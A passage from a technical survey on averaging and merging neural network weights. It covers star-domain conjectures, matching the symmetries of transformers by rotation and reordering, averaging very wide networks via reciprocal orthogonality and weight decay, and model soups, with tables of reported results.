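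Sonthalia and colleagues propose that the solutions form a *star domain*, a weaker structure than the single convex region of the original conjecture. In a star domain, at least one central solution has a low-loss straight line to every other solution, after hidden units are reordered. Two non-central solutions can still have a high loss barrier between them, so the plain average of several solutions may be poor even if a centre exists.

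They searched for such a centre by training a new network to have low loss along the lines to as many as 50 existing ones. They then tested it on networks left out of this training. For ResNet-18, the barrier between the new network and those left out was 0.08 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.38 and 2.91 between ordinary pairs. The barriers are much lower but not zero, so the star domain remains a conjecture for deep networks.

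With a slightly different training objective, these central networks can also be useful in themselves. With 50 source networks, Sonthalia and colleagues measured:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean single network | 95.13% | 77.33% |
| Best of 50 | 95.44% | 77.94% |
| Mean central network | 95.32% | 78.38% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96.27% | 81.30% |

The central network beat the typical member on both datasets but beat the best member only on CIFAR-100. It achieved about a quarter of the ensemble's gain on CIFAR-100 and a sixth on CIFAR-10. It required another training run beyond the original 50.

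### When a matched average beats its members

Matched averages sometimes have a lower loss than any of their members but also a lower accuracy. In one experiment in *Git Re-Basin*, five fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits had test losses between 0.111 and 0.153 and accuracies between 98.54% and 98.71%. Their matched average had a loss of 0.073 and an accuracy of 98.31%.

The likely reason is overconfidence. All five networks classified every training example correctly and had learned to assign probabilities close to 0 or 1, so their occasional mistakes add a lot to the loss. The average gives more moderate probabilities, and *Git Re-Basin* found them better calibrated. But dividing a single network's final outputs by a constant can also moderate its probabilities, without changing its accuracy. A lower loss is therefore weak evidence for averaging unless the individual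 networks have been adjusted in this way.

The pattern also appeared when the networks were trained on different data. *Git Re-Basin* divided CIFAR-100 into two halves, each dominated by a different 50 of the 100 classes, and trained one network on each. The best interpolation between the two had a lower test loss than either network, but not a higher accuracy. An ensemble of the two did better, as did one network trained on all the data. Jordan and colleagues repeated the experiment with REPAIR and standard ResNets and reduced the best interpolated loss from 1.73 to 1.30.

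A more recent finding provides better evidence of a gain in accuracy. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, examined the whole line between matched networks instead of just the midpoint. Accuracy rose slightly near each end before falling toward the middle. The title stands for "Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak", but the peaks are typically about a tenth of the way from each end. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the mean gains over the nearer network were:

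| Width | Matched pairs | Unmatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times ordinary | +0.05 points | −0.04 points |
| 8 times ordinary | +0.12 points | −0.04 points |
| 16 times ordinary | +0.18 points | −0.07 points |

Kiss and colleagues used training data to choose $\lambda$ for each width. They trained 100 networks at each width and used each in only one pair, so the estimates are fairly precise. The gain was negligible at one and two times the ordinary width.

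Moving the same distance in a random direction gave no improvement, so the effect isn't simply a benefit of disturbing the weights. A Taylor expansion shows what a peak near the end requires. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the matched networks, a small step of size $\lambda$ changes the test loss by about

$$\lambda\,g^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\lambda^2\Delta^\top H\Delta ,$$

where $g$ is the slope of the test loss at the first network and $H$ its Hessian. If the direction toward the other network points slightly downhill, the first term dominates for small steps and the loss falls. The second term can then take over and raise it again.

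At 16 times the ordinary width, the step corrected the first network's answers on about 60 of the 10,000 test images and made about 40 correct answers wrong. The second network's top answer was right for about 41 of the 60 corrected images, but an unrelated third network was right for about 39 of them, so the first network doesn't seem to copy the second one's answers. Kiss and colleagues suggest that the second network instead supplies a useful direction for adjusting the first one's decisions.

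A gain of 0.18 points is probably larger than the true benefit of choosing the better of two such networks, since Jordan found that fully trained CIFAR-10 runs barely differ in true accuracy. But an ensemble gains far more. In a separate test with mixing shares tuned on held-out data, the two networks averaged 94.96% accuracy, while their best interpolation reached 95.16% and their ensemble 95.79%. Training one network for longer could plausibly match the interpolation, since extra epochs improved ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet by more than 0.20 points.

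The gain was larger earlier in training. After 60 of the 250 epochs, interpolation raised accuracy from 90.0% to 91.3%, but finishing the training took a single network to 94.9%. Kiss and colleagues also combined the two approaches by averaging the predictions of an interpolated network and one of the original networks. For fully trained networks, this reached 95.85%, 0.06 points more than the ordinary ensemble. It still required running two networks on every input.

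## Matching and averaging transformers

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each word or image patch and carries it through all its layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Each block computes an update from the stream and adds it back. Reordering hidden units is only one way to rewrite a transformer without changing its output, so the methods that worked for image classifiers are not enough to match two transformers.

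### What can change without changing the output

The feed-forward block is an ordinary network with one hidden layer, so its hidden units can be reordered as before. An attention block adds together the outputs of several parallel heads, so the heads can be reordered too.

Each head also has a freedom of its own. If $X$ holds the block's input, with one row per position, a head computes

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_QW_K^\top X^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)XW_VW_O ,$$

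where $d_h$ is the head's width. The softmax term determines how strongly each position draws on every other, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it receives. The four matrices affect the output only through the products $W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_VW_O$. One can therefore replace $W_Q$ by $W_QM$ and $W_K$ by $W_KM^{-\top}$ for any invertible matrix $M$, since $M$ cancels in the product. The same trick works for $W_V$ and $W_O$. (Some ways of encoding word positions act between $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and allow fewer of these changes.)

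This freedom can make a plain average fail even when two heads compute the same attention weights. Suppose a head of width one has $W_Q=W_K=1$ in one network and $W_Q=W_K=-1$ in the other. The product of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ is 1 in both networks, so the heads behave identically. Averaging the matrices separately gives zero for each, and the averaged head weights all positions equally, whatever the input. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) avoids this problem by merging the products and then splitting the result back into separate matrices. The split is usually inexact, because the average of two such products can have twice the rank that one head can represent.

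The largest freedom is in the residual stream. Many transformers normalise the stream with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so for any rotation or reflection $G$,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(xG)=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)\,G .$$

If every matrix that writes to the stream is multiplied by $G$ and every matrix that reads from it is multiplied by $G^\top$, the network computes the same function as before. Every layer has to use the same $G$ because all the layers add to the same stream.

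RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which would break the symmetry, but folding the gains into the next matrix first avoids this. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and most vision transformers use, also subtracts the mean, and this step can be folded into the matrices that write to the residual stream. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that if the gains stay where they are and distinguish all the coordinates, the only symmetries left are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates.

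### Why reordering is too weak

Suppose one network stores two unrelated features along the first two coordinates of its residual stream, and another stores the same features along the two diagonals between those coordinates. However the coordinates are paired, their correlations are only about 0.71 in absolute value. Rotating one network's stream by 45 degrees makes the coordinates match exactly.

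Sign flips alone can make a matching method fail. If a coordinate in one network is the negative of its partner in the other, the two have the lowest possible correlation, so a method that maximises correlation won't pair them. Sweeney scrambled the coordinates of language models with 7 and 8 billion weights in a known way, including random sign flips. Ordinary correlation matching recovered just under half of the original order, while matching by absolute correlation recovered all of it.

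But those were scrambled copies of one model. For separately pretrained models, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, even the best reordering and sign flips of the coordinates predicted one model's activations from the other's less accurately than a constant guess. Only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had a stable partner.

*Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (Verma and Elbayad, 2024) was the first serious attempt to merge language models trained from separate random starts, and it relied only on reordering units. Verma and Elbayad used five versions of BERT, an early language model that fills in masked words, with different initial weights and data orders. They matched units by their activations. For attention, they first found the best pairing of units within every possible pair of heads, then used the scores of those pairings to match the heads.

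Over the ten pairs of models, matching lowered the barrier from 4.95 for a plain average to 3.71, which is still very large. After matching, units correlated at no more than 0.3 on average. Verma and Elbayad note that earlier work found higher correlations in image classifiers such as ResNets. Matching only the residual stream raised the barrier to between 7.3 and 7.6, depending on which activations they compared. They point out that the same reordering of the stream has to fit every layer, which leaves little room to find a good one.

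### Learning the rotation

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, added the rotation and then tuned it on the task itself. Their method has two stages. The first extends weight matching and needs no data:

1. Fold the gains into neighbouring matrices, so that the stream can rotate freely.
2. Collect the weights that read from or write to the stream into matrices $R_A$ and $R_B$, and find the rotation $O$ that minimises $\|R_A-R_BO\|^2$. As with reorderings, only the term $\langle O,R_B^\top R_A\rangle$ depends on the choice. If $R_B^\top R_A$ has the singular value decomposition $USV^\top$, the best choice is $O=UV^\top$.
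3. Match heads by comparing their products $W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_VW_O$, and match feed-forward units by their weights.
4. Repeat. On vision transformers this settled after about five rounds.

At each step, the second stage draws a mixing share $\lambda$ between 0.4 and 0.6, interpolates network A with the rewritten network B, and measures the mixture's loss on a batch of training examples. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation and the reorderings, while the original weights of both networks stay fixed. Gradient steps would turn the rotation and reorderings into arbitrary matrices, so the method replaces each matrix with the nearest true rotation or reordering before using it.

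Theus and colleagues measured these barriers on test data:

| Method | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching, reordering only | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream reordered but not rotated | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
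| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The rotation clearly matters, since learning without a rotation did about as well as weight matching with one. The second stage mostly refined the rotation and barely changed the order of heads and feed-forward units. It also depended on a good start. When it started from weight matching, the vision transformers reached a zero barrier within one or two epochs, but without weight matching a barrier remained after 15.

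These are small models. The vision transformer has six layers, a stream of 256 numbers and about 3 million weights. The GPT-2 has six layers, a stream of 512 numbers and about 45 million weights, more than half of them in its vocabulary table. The GPT-2's remaining barrier of 0.41 means that the worst mixture has a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) about 50% higher than one would expect from the models it combines.

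The matching takes fairly little compute. It took 5 epochs for vision transformers that had trained for 150, and a quarter of an epoch for GPT-2 models that had trained for 5. But it is still training on labelled examples, and it minimizes the loss of the averaged network. A 256-dimensional rotation has 32,640 free angles, which is few compared with 3 million weights but enough to fit the training data to some extent. A fair comparison should therefore give a single network the same number of extra epochs.

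### Models with billions of weights

The largest models anyone seems to have matched and averaged have about 7 billion weights. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the method of Theus and colleagues to publicly released models. They also learned the invertible changes inside each head and rewrote both networks instead of one. Rewriting both made the search easier, though it adds no new possibilities because it is always equivalent to rewriting one.

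Weight matching alone hardly helped at this scale. The barrier for a small vision transformer on ImageNet stayed at 6.58, and for the language model Pythia-410M it rose from 4.99 to 5.65. Learned matching did much better:

| Pair | Plain barrier | After matching | Members | Worst point between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 6.57 | 0.82 | 84.6% and 79.1% | 63.8% |
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 0.66 | 85.8% and 83.0% | 69.4% |
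| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | 17.7 and 17.6 | 22.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2 and 13.0 | 15.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8 and 11.6 | 51.8 |

The vision transformers' scores are accuracies on ImageNet. The language models' scores are perplexities (lower is better) on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

The reported barriers for language models are probably too low. Li and Shen learned the matching on WikiText's training portion and measured the barrier on its test portion, so the mixtures could adapt to WikiText but the original models could not. For Pythia-6.9B, the mixture a tenth of the way along the line between the two models had a perplexity of 9.7, far below that of either original model. Measured against that mixture instead of the original models, the midpoint's loss is higher by about 0.48 rather than 0.18.

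The damage is clearer on other tasks. On SciQ, which has four-choice science questions, Pythia-1B scored 84% and the matched mixture scored 64%. On ARC-Easy, also a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 57% to 37%. On PIQA, which has two choices per question, it fell from 71% to 56%, not far above guessing. Li and Shen suggest that more matching data might help, since they used at most a few hundred million tokens, compared with about 300 billion for pretraining. That seems plausible, but nobody has shown that it helps.

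It is also unclear whether the models in each pair had independent starts. One Pythia model in each pair was trained on a text collection called the Pile and the other on a version without duplicates, and Li and Shen describe the difference in terms of data, not seeds. The high plain barriers don't show that the starts were independent, because networks with the same initial weights can have them too.

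### Shared parts and larger groups

Mixture-of-experts transformers replace a feed-forward block with several parallel ones, the experts, and a gate that weights the experts' outputs for each input. Reordering the experts doesn't change the network's output if the gate's scores are reordered the same way. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* first matches experts between two networks, using either the gate's weights or the experts' own, and then matches the units inside each pair of experts. Four experts can be ordered in 24 ways, and the order this method chose ranked on average between second and fifth best. Loss stayed low along the line between the matched networks in every configuration tested.

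However, only the experts and the gate began from fresh random weights in these experiments. The rest of each transformer was pretrained, shared and frozen. Both networks therefore used the same coordinates for the residual stream, and neither had to be rotated to match the other. That probably explains why reordering was enough here but not for BERT.

Results are much worse with more than two transformers that differ throughout. In *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) pretrained ten vision transformers from different seeds on ImageNet and fine-tuned each on CIFAR-100. The best reached 85.1% accuracy. They then applied *Git Re-Basin* and averaged the weights of all ten. No fine-tuning setting produced an averaged model with accuracy above 1%, the level of guessing.

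Falk and colleagues suggest that the matching may not suit transformers, that ten networks may be too many, or that an equal mixture may be the wrong choice. Other findings support the first two explanations: reordering leaves a large barrier even between two small transformers, and matching several classifiers to one reference leaves barriers among the rest. The test was also unusually hard because three of the ten networks had been pretrained without labels, on a different task from the other seven. It provides little evidence about what learned rotations could do for a group. Theus and colleagues tested only pairs and leave larger groups to future work.

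### The choice of optimiser

In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether the optimiser affects which networks can be connected by a low-loss path. They compared AdamW, the usual choice for transformers, with Muon, a newer optimiser that produces weight matrices with more even singular values. For networks with one hidden layer, they constructed a case in which the two optimisers' solutions lie in separate zero-loss regions, so every path between them crosses a loss barrier.

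In practice the difference was small. They trained GPT-2 models of about 30 million weights from five seeds on each of five text collections and matched them with the method of Theus and colleagues. Barriers on the straight line between two matched models ranged from 0.26 to 0.45 for AdamW and from 0.18 to 0.43 for Muon. This roughly reproduces the earlier GPT-2 result, in which the barrier also stayed above zero.

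Zhang and colleagues then trained an extra network to serve as a bend in the path, which cut the barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06. A bent path also connected a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon. Like the curved paths between image classifiers, these bent paths are not evidence that averaging works.

### Whether any average beats its members

None of these experiments shows an equal average of separately started transformers with higher accuracy than its better member. A zero barrier, which only the small vision transformers reached, promises no more than the members' mean loss. There are a few hints of gains elsewhere on the line, all of them weak:

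- On several language-understanding tasks, mixtures of fine-tuned BERT models had a lower loss than either parent at about 15% of the way from each end. Verma and Elbayad report this for loss, which overconfident classifiers can reduce without answering more questions correctly.
- A tenth of the way from the better ViT-Large, accuracy was 85.89%, compared with 85.82% for that network alone. This is about 35 of the 50,000 test images, at the best of eleven points on the line, and the two smaller vision transformers showed no such gain.
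- On text unlike their training data, models along the bent path from AdamW to Muon had a lower loss than the ends' losses, mixed in the same shares, would predict. That comparison is with a weighted mean, not with the better end, and the path had extra training.

The first two resemble the small accuracy peaks near the ends of the line between wide ResNets. That experiment is worth repeating on transformers, with many pairs of models and a separate set for choosing $\lambda$. Matching the two 6.9-billion-weight models took about a day on four GPUs, so computing time is not the main obstacle. For now, people who merge large language models mostly start from a common pretrained model, which *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the most important factor in whether such models connect.

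## Averaging very wide networks without matching

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that separate starts average well if the networks are wide and someone first reorders their hidden units. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, which appeared in October 2025, Ito and colleagues showed that enough width can make the reordering unnecessary. They trained pairs of image classifiers from different seeds, made each design 16 or 32 times its ordinary width, and averaged the weights with the units in whatever order training had left them. The table gives the accuracy lost at the midpoint, compared with the mean of the two members:

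| Networks | Data | Width | Lost without matching | Lost with weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 times | 0.5 ± 0.2 points | 0.0 ± 0.1 points |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 16 times | 2.5 ± 0.7 points | 4.9 ± 4.4 points |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 16 times | 1.3 ± 1.6 points | 7.0 ± 3.7 points |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 32 times | 2.7 ± 1.5 points | 5.1 ± 2.9 points |

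The spreads are standard deviations over only three pairs, so the table is weak evidence that matching does harm. At smaller widths, matching usually helped.

These networks are very large for the task. The fully connected ones have three hidden layers of 8,192 units and about 141 million weights, compared with under a million at the ordinary width of 512.

A moderate increase in width isn't enough to make averaging work without matching. In *Partial Fusion of Neural Networks*, Morelli and Eckstein (2026) averaged pairs of fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, without matching them first. The average scored 20.6% with 25 units per layer, 75.2% with 200, and 56.5% with 400, although the networks being averaged scored about 97%. Since the score fell between 200 and 400 units, something besides width must matter.

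### Two computations side by side

Let $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ be the outputs of layer $\ell$ in networks A and B. If the ReLU units treat the two signals additively, the first layer of the averaged network outputs $(a_1+b_1)/2$. The second layer then computes

$$\frac{W_2^A+W_2^B}{2}\cdot\frac{a_1+b_1}{2}=\frac14\Big(W_2^Aa_1+W_2^Bb_1+W_2^Ab_1+W_2^Ba_1\Big).$$

The terms $W_2^Aa_1$ and $W_2^Bb_1$ are what the networks compute on their own. The other two are interference, in which one network's weights act on the other's activations. Ito and colleagues use the name *reciprocal orthogonality* for the case where the interference is zero in every layer after the first. Both computations then pass through the averaged network without disturbing each other, and each layer halves the signal again:

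$$\text{output of layer }\ell=2^{-\ell}\,(a_\ell+b_\ell).$$

In general, with shares $\lambda$ of A and $1-\lambda$ of B, the factor $2^{-\ell}$ becomes $\lambda^\ell$ for A and $(1-\lambda)^\ell$ for B. This property is called *layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity*.

It holds only approximately in real networks. As Ito and colleagues widened their networks, the interference became smaller relative to the networks' own signals. At the largest widths, the averaged network's final outputs pointed in almost the same direction as those of an ensemble.

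Matching makes two networks more alike, but reciprocal orthogonality requires them to be different. If B were an exact copy of A, the interference terms would be as large as the others, and the average would work because all four terms were the same. A pair that is only partly alike may get neither benefit. That could explain why weight matching did poorly in the table, since it made the two networks' active units overlap more.

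### A four-layer example

Suppose a network has four layers and three classes, and that class 1 is correct for some input. The raw outputs, called logits, become probabilities through the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. With perfect reciprocal orthogonality, the logits of the weight average are the sum of the members' logits divided by $2^4=16$:

| | Logits | Probability of class 1 | Loss |
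|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 9, 3, 0 | 99.7% | 0.003 |
| Network B | 7, 5, 0 | 88.0% | 0.128 |
| Ensemble (mean logits) | 8, 4, 0 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| Weight average | 1, 0.5, 0 | 50.6% | 0.680 |

The weight average picks the same class as the ensemble, because dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change which is largest. But its probabilities are far too close to uniform, so its loss is much higher. This is a mild form of variance collapse, in which the signal shrinks but the features stay separate.

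*Temperature calibration* corrects the loss by dividing all logits by one constant, the temperature, chosen to minimize loss on held-out data. Here a temperature of 1/8 turns the weight average's logits back into those of the ensemble. Ito and colleagues calibrated every network along the line, including the two members, so the members had the same advantage. After calibration, the unmatched averages at the widths in the first table had a loss only 0.01 to 0.09 above the members' mean.

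The signal shrank exponentially with depth in the fully connected networks, as the formula predicts. It didn't in VGG-11 or ResNet-20, presumably because batch normalisation restored the scale at each layer once its statistics had been recomputed.

The formula also implies that one member quickly dominates as the mixture moves away from the midpoint. In the four-layer network, shares of 60% for A and 40% for B give weights in the ratio $0.6^4:0.4^4$, so the mixture acts like an ensemble in which A counts for about 84% and B for 16%.

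### Why weight decay matters

A weight matrix produces almost no output from another network's activations if it responds to only a few directions and those activations lie mostly in other directions. Such a matrix has a low *rank* (the number of independent directions in its output). Earlier work had found that widening a network lowers the rank of its weight matrices relative to their size, and that stronger weight decay also lowers the rank.

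Ito and colleagues found that most hidden units in the widest networks received almost no signal, and that the few active units in one network were seldom in the same positions as those in the other. If 5% of 8,192 units are active in each network, in random positions, then each has about 410 active units, and only about 20 positions are active in both.

Sparse activity also explains why the ReLU units treat the signals additively. If only one network sends a signal to a given unit, that signal has nothing to mix with. Some additivity would appear even without sparsity. For two long vectors of independent normal numbers, applying ReLU to the sum gives nearly the same direction as adding the two ReLU outputs, with a cosine similarity of about 0.93. The similarities measured in wide networks were higher, so sparsity probably accounts for the difference.

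When weight decay was reduced from 0.003 to 0.0001, even wide VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks had large barriers, and both additivity and reciprocal orthogonality no longer held.

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, proved a related result that shows what weight decay removes. They considered two networks with one hidden layer, trained on different tasks whose inputs are nearly perpendicular, with every dot product between them at most $\varepsilon$. For an input $x$ that resembles the first task's, adding the second network's hidden weights changes the first network's output by at most

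$$\|W_0x\|\,(1-\eta\gamma)^t+\varepsilon\,\frac{1-(1-\eta\gamma)^t}{\gamma},$$

where $W_0$ holds the second network's initial hidden weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay and $t$ is the number of training steps. Random initial weights respond to every input, including those of the other task. Training never removes this response in directions the training data don't cover, but weight decay shrinks it at every step. In their main synthetic experiments, with $\eta=1$, $\gamma=0.0001$ and 100,000 steps, the factor $(1-\eta\gamma)^t$ is about 0.00005. With a tenth of that weight decay it would be 0.37.

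The bound is of little use for two starts on the same data, because their inputs are identical rather than perpendicular. In the experiments, adding weights failed when the inputs weren't perpendicular or when weight decay was too weak. Wide networks can avoid the first problem because their hidden activations may be nearly perpendicular even when their inputs are the same.

A lack of weight decay may also explain the poor averages that Morelli and Eckstein found. Their training recipe lists none for the fully connected networks. In a later experiment on the same digits, plain averages of networks with 512 units per layer and weight decay of 0.003 scored 93.4%, compared with 56.5% for averages of Morelli and Eckstein's 400-unit networks. The two experiments also used different activation functions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay.

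Another possible explanation, that wide networks sit in flatter regions of the loss, seems incomplete. Ito and colleagues found that wide networks hardly lost any accuracy when moved in a random direction by the distance between two networks trained from separate starts. But a random move leaves the hidden activations almost unchanged, whereas networks trained from separate starts have very different activations. Flatness also wouldn't explain why the averaged network needs temperature calibration.

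### Reordering units to keep them apart

If interference is the problem, a good reordering should place the networks' active units in different positions. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, from November 2026, does this. For each hidden layer, it looks for the reordering $P$ of network B's units that minimises the average over inputs of

$$\|W_{\ell+1}^A\,P\,b_\ell\|^2+\|W_{\ell+1}^B\,P^\top a_\ell\|^2 .$$

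The first term measures how strongly A's weights respond to B's reordered activations, and the second measures the reverse. If both networks relied on the first unit of a two-unit layer, weight matching would tend to leave B's units in order, while this method would swap them.

Each layer has its own separate problem, because reordering the next layer's units doesn't change the lengths in the formula. But $P$ appears twice in each squared term, so this is a *quadratic* assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm can't solve directly. The method finds an approximate solution:

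1. Allow mixtures of reorderings as well as single ones, starting from the existing order.
2. Approximate the objective by a linear function around the current mixture. Minimising that function is an ordinary assignment problem.
3. Move toward its solution by the step that lowers the true objective most, and repeat.
4. Take the single reordering nearest to the final mixture, unless an earlier candidate had less interference.

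One version measures the activations on 1% of the training images, without using their labels. The other needs no data and replaces the activations with the weights that produce them. Both versions were tested against plain averaging and weight matching, with these accuracies for equal averages:

| Networks | Data | Width | Members | Plain average | Weight matching | Less interference (weights) | Less interference (activations) |
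|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 512 units | 97.6% | 93.4% | 97.6% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 512 units | 87.9% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 85.5% | 85.1% |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 16 times | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 89.5% | 92.0% |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-100 | 2 times | 65.6% | 37.9% | 54.2% | 65.0% | 64.6% |
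| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 32 times | 74.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 70.2% | 73.2% |

Reducing interference beat weight matching everywhere except on handwritten digits, and it reduced the width needed. VGG-11 no longer had to be 16 times wider than usual, and the fully connected networks needed 512 units per layer instead of 8,192, but ResNet-20 still had to be very wide.

In the last row, plain averages of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 still lost 13 points at 32 times the ordinary width, although Ito and colleagues originally reported that widening eventually removed the barrier on that dataset too.

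### Adding the weights instead

With reciprocal orthogonality, one can also add the two networks' weights instead of averaging them. Each layer then outputs $a_\ell+b_\ell$, without halving the signal. In the four-layer example, the logits become 16, 8 and 0, twice the ensemble's mean.

For ReLU networks without biases, adding and averaging give the same predicted classes, since doubling every weight only multiplies the output by a constant. This no longer holds with biases, because averaging halves each layer's biases only once, while the signal reaching a deep layer has already shrunk by more than half. The biases therefore become too strong in deep layers, whereas adding keeps them in proportion to the signal.

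*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* mapped the loss over the triangle formed by network A, the reordered network B and their sum. After calibration, the loss stayed low throughout the triangle, not just on the line from A to B. Each map shows a single pair of networks.

Addition was most useful for networks trained on different data. In one test, one network had learned handwritten digits and the other Fashion-MNIST. Both had ten outputs, so a single output represented both the digit 0 and T-shirts. On the combined test images, the sum had a loss of about 1.2, compared with 1.5 for weight matching and 1.9 for a plain average. The sum's accuracy was slightly below the ensemble's, and the cosine similarity between their logits was above 0.99.

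The method also merged ResNet-20 networks that had each learned five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. These networks again shared their outputs, so each output covered two classes. The sum reached 83.3% accuracy, against 79.5% for the ensemble. In all these tests, weight matching was less accurate than plain averaging, even where its loss was lower, probably because networks trained on different classes have fewer similar units to pair. The comparison doesn't include a network trained on both datasets from the beginning, the natural alternative for anyone who has all the data.

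### Whether these averages beat their members

If a weight average behaved like an ensemble, it should beat its members. In Morelli and Eckstein's experiments, ensembles of two 400-unit networks scored 97.9% on handwritten digits, while the members scored 97.2% and 97.4%. Ito and colleagues' unmatched averages instead lost 0.5 to 2.7 points. Their outputs were close to the ensemble's, but evidently not close enough on images where a small error changes the predicted class.

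The newer method comes closer. Its best VGG-11 average on CIFAR-10 was 0.4 points more accurate than the members' mean, but the standard deviation across three pairs was 0.65 points. The loss is somewhat clearer evidence of a gain. It was 0.374 for the average and 0.393 for the members, with standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.005. Because the members were calibrated too, this gain can't come merely from correcting their overconfidence. But the result is from only three pairs, and most of the other averages had a higher loss than their members.

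The strong weight decay may also limit how well the individual networks perform. When Ito and colleagues trained with Sophia, an optimiser that uses the curvature of the loss, the individual networks improved but the barriers grew. They kept the other settings the same, so better tuning might remove this trade-off. All the evidence comes from small image-classification datasets, and neither paper tested transformers.

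For someone who wants one accurate network, the accuracy of the individual networks matters as much as the barrier. The ResNet-20 networks that averaged best here scored 91.9% individually and 92.0% after averaging. The ResNet-18 networks that Morelli and Eckstein trained on the same dataset scored about 94.6% each without averaging.

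## Averaging runs that branch from one starting point

Most weight averages that outperform the individual networks in them combine fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network. The copies differ only in their later data order, settings or output layer. Their hidden units start in the same order and usually stay in it, so the units don't need to be matched before averaging. These results are therefore almost no evidence that averaging works for networks trained from independent random starts.

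### How much training two runs have to share

Federated averaging trains one network across many phones without collecting their data. Each phone trains a copy of the current network on its own examples, a server averages the copies, and the next round begins from that average. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) and tested how the starting weights affect averaging. They trained two small networks on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits, mixed their weights in different proportions, and measured the loss of each mixture on the full training set. The equal average had a much higher loss than either network when the two had different random starts, but a much lower loss than either when they shared one.

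Part of that gain came from training the networks on different data. Each network had begun to overfit its own 600 digits, and averaging cancelled some of their separate mistakes. Averaging two runs on the same 600 digits would have helped less.

A shared random start isn't enough to make averaging work for larger image classifiers, as Frankle and colleagues showed with copies that differed only in data order and image distortions. To find how much training the copies must share, they trained one network for $k$ steps, copied it, trained both copies separately to the end, and checked whether error rose on the line between their weights. On CIFAR-10, the rise disappeared if the copies separated after about 3% of training for ResNet-20 and 1.5% for VGG-16. On ImageNet, the copies had to share about 20% of training for ResNet-50 and 17% for Inception-v3.

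Pretraining usually lasts far longer than that. But fine-tuning then switches to another task, often with a new output layer, and some fine-tuned copies end up with a barrier between them.

### The uniform soup and the greedy soup

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, proposed averaging as a replacement for the last step of a hyperparameter search. Normally someone fine-tunes a network many times with different settings, keeps the run with the best held-out score, and throws the others away. A *uniform soup* averages all of them with equal shares. A greedy soup chooses its members:

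1. Set aside some data for scoring. For ImageNet, this was about 2% of the training set.
2. Fine-tune the copies and sort them by held-out accuracy, best first.
3. Start the soup with the best run.
4. Add the next run to the soup, so that all members have equal shares, and score the new average on the held-out data.
5. Keep the new member if accuracy has not fallen. Otherwise remove it.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until every run has had one chance.

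Suppose the best run scores 80.0%, and averaging it with the next one gives 80.3%, so the second run is kept. If adding a third lowers the score to 80.1%, the third is dropped, and the fourth is averaged with the first two instead.

A greedy soup starts from the run that scores best on held-out data and adds another run to the average only if the score doesn't drop, so it can't score below the best run on that data. It may still do worse than that run on new data, so the final score has to come from examples that weren't used to build the soup. Building it takes no further training, only one evaluation for each run tried.

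### Gains over the best run

Wortsman and colleagues tested greedy soups on ImageNet with three large pretrained networks. CLIP and ALIGN had been trained on images paired with text, and ViT-G on about three billion labelled images. The runs differed in settings including the learning rate and the distortions applied to training images.

| Network | Runs | Runs in the greedy soup | Gain over the best run |
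|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 72 | 5 | 0.7 points |
| ALIGN | 12 | 5 | 0.5 points |
| ViT-G | 58 | 14 | 0.2 points |

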